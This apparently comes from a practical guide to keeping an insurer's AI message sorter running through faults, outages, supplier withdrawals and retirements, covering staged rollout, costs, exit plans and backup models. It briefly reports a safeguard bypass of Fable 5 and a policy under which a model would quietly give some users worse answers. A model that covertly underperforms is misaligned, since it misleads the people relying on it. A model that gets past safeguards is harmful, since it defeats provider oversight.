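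If nobody can explain the fault, passing a retest is weaker evidence than usual, because an intermittent fault may not appear that day. But while the insurer waits for an explanation, manual sorting costs it £90,000 a month more than a working AI would. It is probably reasonable to bring back a message sorter without knowing the cause if the insurer doubles the length of each stage, keeps clerks on messages about danger to people, and has the head of risk sign a note accepting the uncertainty. If an agent has deleted records or moved money, the insurer should leave those permissions off until somebody can explain what happened.

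### Return in stages

Each stage exposes more customers to the system, so the insurer should write down what it must show before moving on.

| Stage | What the AI does | Minimum time | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sorts test messages only | One day | It passes the acceptance test on messages the vendor hasn't seen |
| 2 | Labels live messages silently while clerks do the sorting | One week | It misses no more than 12 of about 700 urgent messages |
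| 3 | Sorts a tenth of live messages, and clerks read everything it marks routine | Three days | No crude failures, such as filing refused messages as routine |
| 4 | Sorts half of live messages | One week | It misses no more than 12 of 700 known cases, at 100 a day |
| 5 | Sorts everything | Ten days of extra checks | Fewer than 18 misses in 1,000 known cases, after which the usual stop rule applies |

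A system with a true miss rate of 1% would stay within the limit of 12 misses in 700 about 97% of the time, while a system with a rate of 2.7% would do so only about 7% of the time. In the second stage, the insurer should judge urgency partly by what later happened to the customer, because the clerks will miss some emergencies too.

An agent should regain its permissions in stages, as well as its volume of work. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency recommends starting agents on lower-risk uses before expanding their autonomy and privileges (ASD, 2026), and the same order makes sense after an incident. The insurer's agent could start by reading claims, then draft replies for staff to send, then book plumbers, and make payments last, if at all.

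Automatic schemes can restore permissions much too quickly for this purpose. *SafeHarness* (2026) reduces an agent's privileges after undoing an attack, then raises them by one level after a run of, say, five safe actions. That may suit a single task, but an agent that fails on 45% of its actions would still complete five safe ones in a row about one time in 20. An insurer that wants to show a failure rate below 1% needs about 300 clean actions, preferably on different kinds of claim.

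If the system fails at any stage, it should go back to the first stage. After a second failure, the insurer should probably keep its clerks on the work and start looking for a replacement system.

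## When to switch, and how to be ready

A business may replace an AI system by choice or because it has lost access to it. A business that chooses to switch can set the date and test the replacement properly, while one that loses access may get a few months' warning or none. In both cases it helps to have a second source, which is an alternative model or supplier that the business has already tested for the same task.

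### Reasons to leave by choice

A failed retest is the clearest reason to leave, because the insurer has test results showing the problem. Repeated unexplained changes are harder to judge. One could be bad luck, but if the weekly test results shift twice in six months and the vendor can't explain either shift, the insurer can't rely on any result for long.

How much a supplier's refusal to give information matters depends on the information. A provider has good reasons to keep some details of training private, but a vendor probably has no good reason to hide which model release produces the labels. In 2026, Willison drew attention to a policy in the system card for Claude Fable and Mythos. If a user asked for help developing advanced language models, Claude would limit its effectiveness without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible.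 The restriction would not have affected an insurer, but it shows that a provider can deliberately give some customers worse answers without telling them at the time. The insurer can put its questions in writing, allow a month for the reply, and count silence as a refusal.

The last reason is that something better has become available. It has to be enough of an improvement to pay for the move.

### What a move costs

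Suppose moving would cost the insurer £60,000. It would spend £15,000 on choosing a supplier and agreeing a contract, and £15,000 on connecting the new system and rewriting the instructions. The other £30,000 is for extra missed emergencies, if the new system misses another 0.5% of urgent messages in its first month. The time needed to recover this is

days to recover the cost = cost of moving ÷ (urgent messages a day × fall in miss rate × cost of a miss)

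If the insurer receives 100 urgent messages a day and each miss costs £2,000, cutting the miss rate from 1.5% to 1% saves £1,000 a day, and the switch pays for itself in 60 days. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.9% saves £200 a day, so the switch takes 300 days to pay for itself, and there may be a better model by then. The insurer also couldn't be sure that such a small improvement was real, because it would amount to two or three messages in a test of 2,400 urgent ones.

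The cost of staying includes losses from future faults. A ten-day fault that raises the miss rate from 1% to 2.7% costs more than £30,000. If the current supplier has two more such faults a year than its rival, moving would pay for itself within a year even if both systems did equally well on the acceptance test. The insurer won't know how often the rival has faults, but it can run its weekly test on both systems for three months before deciding.

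### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a US export control directive to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

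The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same ones. Customers could do nothing about it, regardless of who was right.

On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5's return to some US organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these included more than 100 companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible, so customers there may have waited longer.

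Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming work. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later rewrote Fable 5's separate biology classifier. According to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company had deliberately made the original very broad so that it could release the model sooner.

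If the insurer's system had used Fable 5, it would have needed a full acceptance test on 1 July. Suppose the insurer sells cover against hacking, and a customer describes an ongoing attack in technical detail. The classifier might block the message, and Opus 4.8 would then supply the label. The older model may sort such messages well, but the insurer would have to check, and the vendor's software would have to record which model answered.

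On the earlier figures, sorting messages by hand costs the insurer £3,000 a day more than using a working AI, so a 19-day outage would cost £57,000. A second source that missed 1.3% of urgent messages instead of 1% would add only £600 a day, or £11,400 over the same period.

The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so a customer that had kept its previous model connected could go back to it. This is a good reason to keep the old set-up for a few weeks after any switch. But an older model from the same provider won't help if the whole company becomes unavailable.

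### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the US government had acted against Anthropic as a whole. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

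The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, in letters dated 3 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the designation applied to defence contracts and did not stop contractors from using Claude in their other work. The government later accepted this in court, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) by Wiley, another law firm. A contractor that had acted on Hegseth's post would have removed Claude from far more of its business than the law required.

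The Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Mayer Brown warned that some contractors might breach their contracts by continuing to use Claude for defence work. It advised them to list every use of Anthropic's products in government work, look for alternatives, and record what a change would cost.

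One of the two laws the Pentagon used sets tight deadlines once the government issues a formal exclusion order. A contractor that then finds it has used a banned product in its government work must report this within three business days and describe its remedy within ten. According to Wiley, the government had not issued such an order against Anthropic by early April.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 26 March, a California judge blocked the part that rested on the other law, and on 3 April the federal government's purchasing agency restored Anthropic's products. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the rest of the designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) reports that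 the vote was 2–1 and that on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Because the rules change this often, customers that have to stop using a model should disconnect it but keep its instructions and test results.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a popular programming tool, let developers use models from several providers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but withheld future models,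 including Astra.

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for ending access, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the deal also strengthens protections on how others use its models and their outputs.

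A business that moved off OpenAI's models in September therefore paid for a move it turned out not to need, while one that did nothing was lucky. The better plan was to test a replacement at once but delay the switch until the last safe date. If the switch takes four weeks and the business wants two weeks to spare, it has to start six weeks before the cutoff, which in this case meant starting on 1 October. A customer that waited for better news would have heard about the extension only when the deadline arrived.

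Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. But several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on models supplied through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). The insurer can ask its vendor whether the message sorter would work with the insurer's own account, and which of its functions would stop working.

European law gives customers little protection here. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. It isn't settled whether those rules cover access to AI models, and they don't protect customers whose provider stops supplying them. The insurer should therefore ask whether its vendor's contract with the provider would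 survive if another company bought the vendor.

### Planned retirement

Most models disappear simply because the provider retires them. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice when it withdrew a preview of GPT-4.5 from its API that July. Amazon's cloud service promised at least six months. Providers can revise these policies, so the insurer should check the current ones and have the vendor put a notice period in the contract.

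Sixty days is barely enough for a customer that starts from nothing. The figures below are illustrative.

| Task | New supplier | Second source already tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a supplier, agree a contract and check data protection | 21 days | None |
| Connect the system and adapt the instructions | 7 days | None |
| Run the acceptance test | 2 days | 2 days |
| Run silently on live messages | 14 days | 14 days |
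| Sort a tenth of messages, then half | 10 days | 10 days |
| Total | 54 days | 26 days |

With a new supplier, the insurer would finish six days early. If the vendor took two weeks to pass on the notice, the insurer would finish eight days late, or later still if the first candidate failed the acceptance test. With a second source, it would have more than a month to spare. The provider's suggested replacement needs the same tests as any other model, since a newer version can miss more emergencies even if it makes fewer errors overall.

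The insurer should also ask for the retirement date of any model it is about to adopt. A model with eight months left may not be worth a move that takes ten months to pay for itself.

### How to prepare

Preparation is mostly dull work, and the insurer can do it in a few days a year.

1. List every dependency, including models inside software that the insurer bought for some other purpose. The telephone system may use one to transcribe calls, and the claims software may use another to read attachments. For each, write down the supplier, the model and its provider, who could withdraw it, and what staff would do the next morning. If a supplier won't name the model, record that too.
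2. Choose a second source that doesn't depend on the same companies. A rival vendor's message sorter is a poor backup if it runs on the same provider's model.
3. Keep the instructions and tests portable. The definition of "urgent", the examples, the test messages and the correct labels should be in ordinary files that the insurer controls. It should also keep a version of the instructions adapted to the second source, because wording that works well with one model may work badly with another.
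4. Open the account in advance. The second source needs a signed contract, approval to receive customers' data, and a usage limit high enough for 2,000 messages a day. When a popular model disappears, many customers probably look for a replacement at once, and new ones may have to wait.
5. Run the acceptance test on the second source every three months, and whenever its version changes. It doesn't have to be as good as the main system to be useful in an emergency. If clerks miss 2% of urgent messages, a second source that reliably misses 1.5% is better than sorting by hand, and much cheaper.
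6. Rehearse the switch twice a year with live messages, with clerks checking the labels. Someone other than the person who set up the second source should make the switch, using only the written instructions.
7. Record how long it took. The insurer needs two times, one from the decision to the first label from the second source, and one until staff have dealt with all the messages that arrived in between.

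Suppose the first rehearsal takes six hours because nobody can find a password. About 500 messages would arrive in that time, including about 25 urgent ones, and clerks would have to sort them by hand until the second source was working. If the next rehearsal takes 40 minutes, the insurer may need only one clerk on call.

The rehearsal should also test switching back to the main system. Before they switch back, staff should check that no messages were lost or sorted twice.

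This could take about 60 hours of staff time a year, or £1,800 at £30 an hour. In the 19-day outage, the second source would have saved more than £45,000 compared with sorting by hand. On these figures, the preparation is worth paying for even if such an outage happens only once in 20 years.

### Exit plans in financial regulation

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required much of this from banks, most insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. For each service that supports a critical or important function, it needs an exit plan that covers the supplier's failure and a decline in service quality. The firm must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract for the service must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing it while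 the firm moves elsewhere.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to have an exit plan for every material outsourcing arrangement. The plan has to cover both an orderly departure and a "stressed exit", for example after the supplier becomes insolvent. Under separate rules on resilience, a firm must set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. If the insurer decides that no urgent message may wait more than two hours, a six-hour switch is too slow unless clerks can handle urgent messages in the meantime.

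An insurer would have to decide whether its message sorter is important enough for these rules to apply. It probably is if customers report emergencies by message, though a lawyer should check. Smaller firms and those outside finance can still use the rules as a checklist.

The vendor can promise in the contract to keep its own service running for a six-month transition period, but it can't keep a model available after the provider has withdrawn it or a government has restricted it. The exit plan should therefore include a version that assumes no notice.

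### When two models make the same mistakes

A second source protects the insurer well against losing a supplier, but less well against errors, because different models often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one public set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question would agree a third of the time.

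Models from the same provider or with the same design tended to make more similar errors, so choosing a different provider helps. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and designs differed. The study's models are now old, and it tested them on multiple-choice questions rather than customer messages, so the insurer should measure the overlap in errors on its own test.

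The overlap makes a large difference if the insurer uses the second model to check the first. Suppose each misses 1% of urgent messages. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss one urgent message in 10,000, or about four a year. If the second model misses 30% of the messages the first one misses, both would miss about 110 a year.

The insurer should compare the individual messages each model missed, as well as the two miss rates. A second model with a slightly higher miss rate may be a better checker if it misses different messages. If both models miss messages that mention the emergency only in the last line, a third model may not help, but an instruction to read the whole message might. If both models received messages through the same software, the vendor's 300-word limit would also cause both to miss emergencies.

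### What a router adds

A router is a program that sends each message to one of several models, or moves messages to a backup when the usual model fails. It can make switching almost instant, but every message then passes through one more piece of software that can fail or leak data.

Suppose each of two models is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, they will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. A router that is down 0.1% of the time adds nearly nine hours. The insurer would still have much less downtime than with one model, but almost all of it would come from the router. The mail rule that sends everything to the clerks should therefore work without the router.

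A router can also switch models without anyone noticing. If it moves a third of the messages to the backup one afternoon because the main model is slow, the labels will look the same to the clerks. Even Anthropic took weeks to find its routing mistake in 2025. The insurer should allow the router to use only models that have passed the acceptance test, record the model and version behind every label, and have the router alert someone whenever it switches. The insurer should also test the router's choices, especially if the router sends messages that look easy to a cheaper model, because a dull complaint about a premium can look easy and still end with an emergency.

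### Openly released models as a fallback

The insurer could also download an openly released model and run it on its own server. The provider can't retire or change that copy without warning, and customers' messages don't have to leave the insurer. A government could still forbid the model's use, and the licence may restrict some uses.

In return, the insurer takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. It has to secure the server, install updates, restrict access, and watch for newly discovered weaknesses in the model. It also loses the provider's filters and monitoring for abuse. That loss matters little if the system can only attach one of two labels, but if it replies to customers, some of whom may write about suicide or violence, the insurer would have to build and test its own safeguards.

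At £2 an hour, keeping a server running on standby all year would also cost about £17,500, which is hard to justify for an emergency that may never happen. The insurer could start it only when needed, but the rehearsals would then have to include starting it. A small model that runs on an ordinary office computer might be enough, if it passes the acceptance test.

Another company could host the open model for the insurer, but the insurer would again depend on a supplier that might change the software or store the model's numbers less precisely. The insurer can at least keep its own copy of the model file. If the host closes or raises its prices, the insurer can then move the same model to another host and repeat the tests there.
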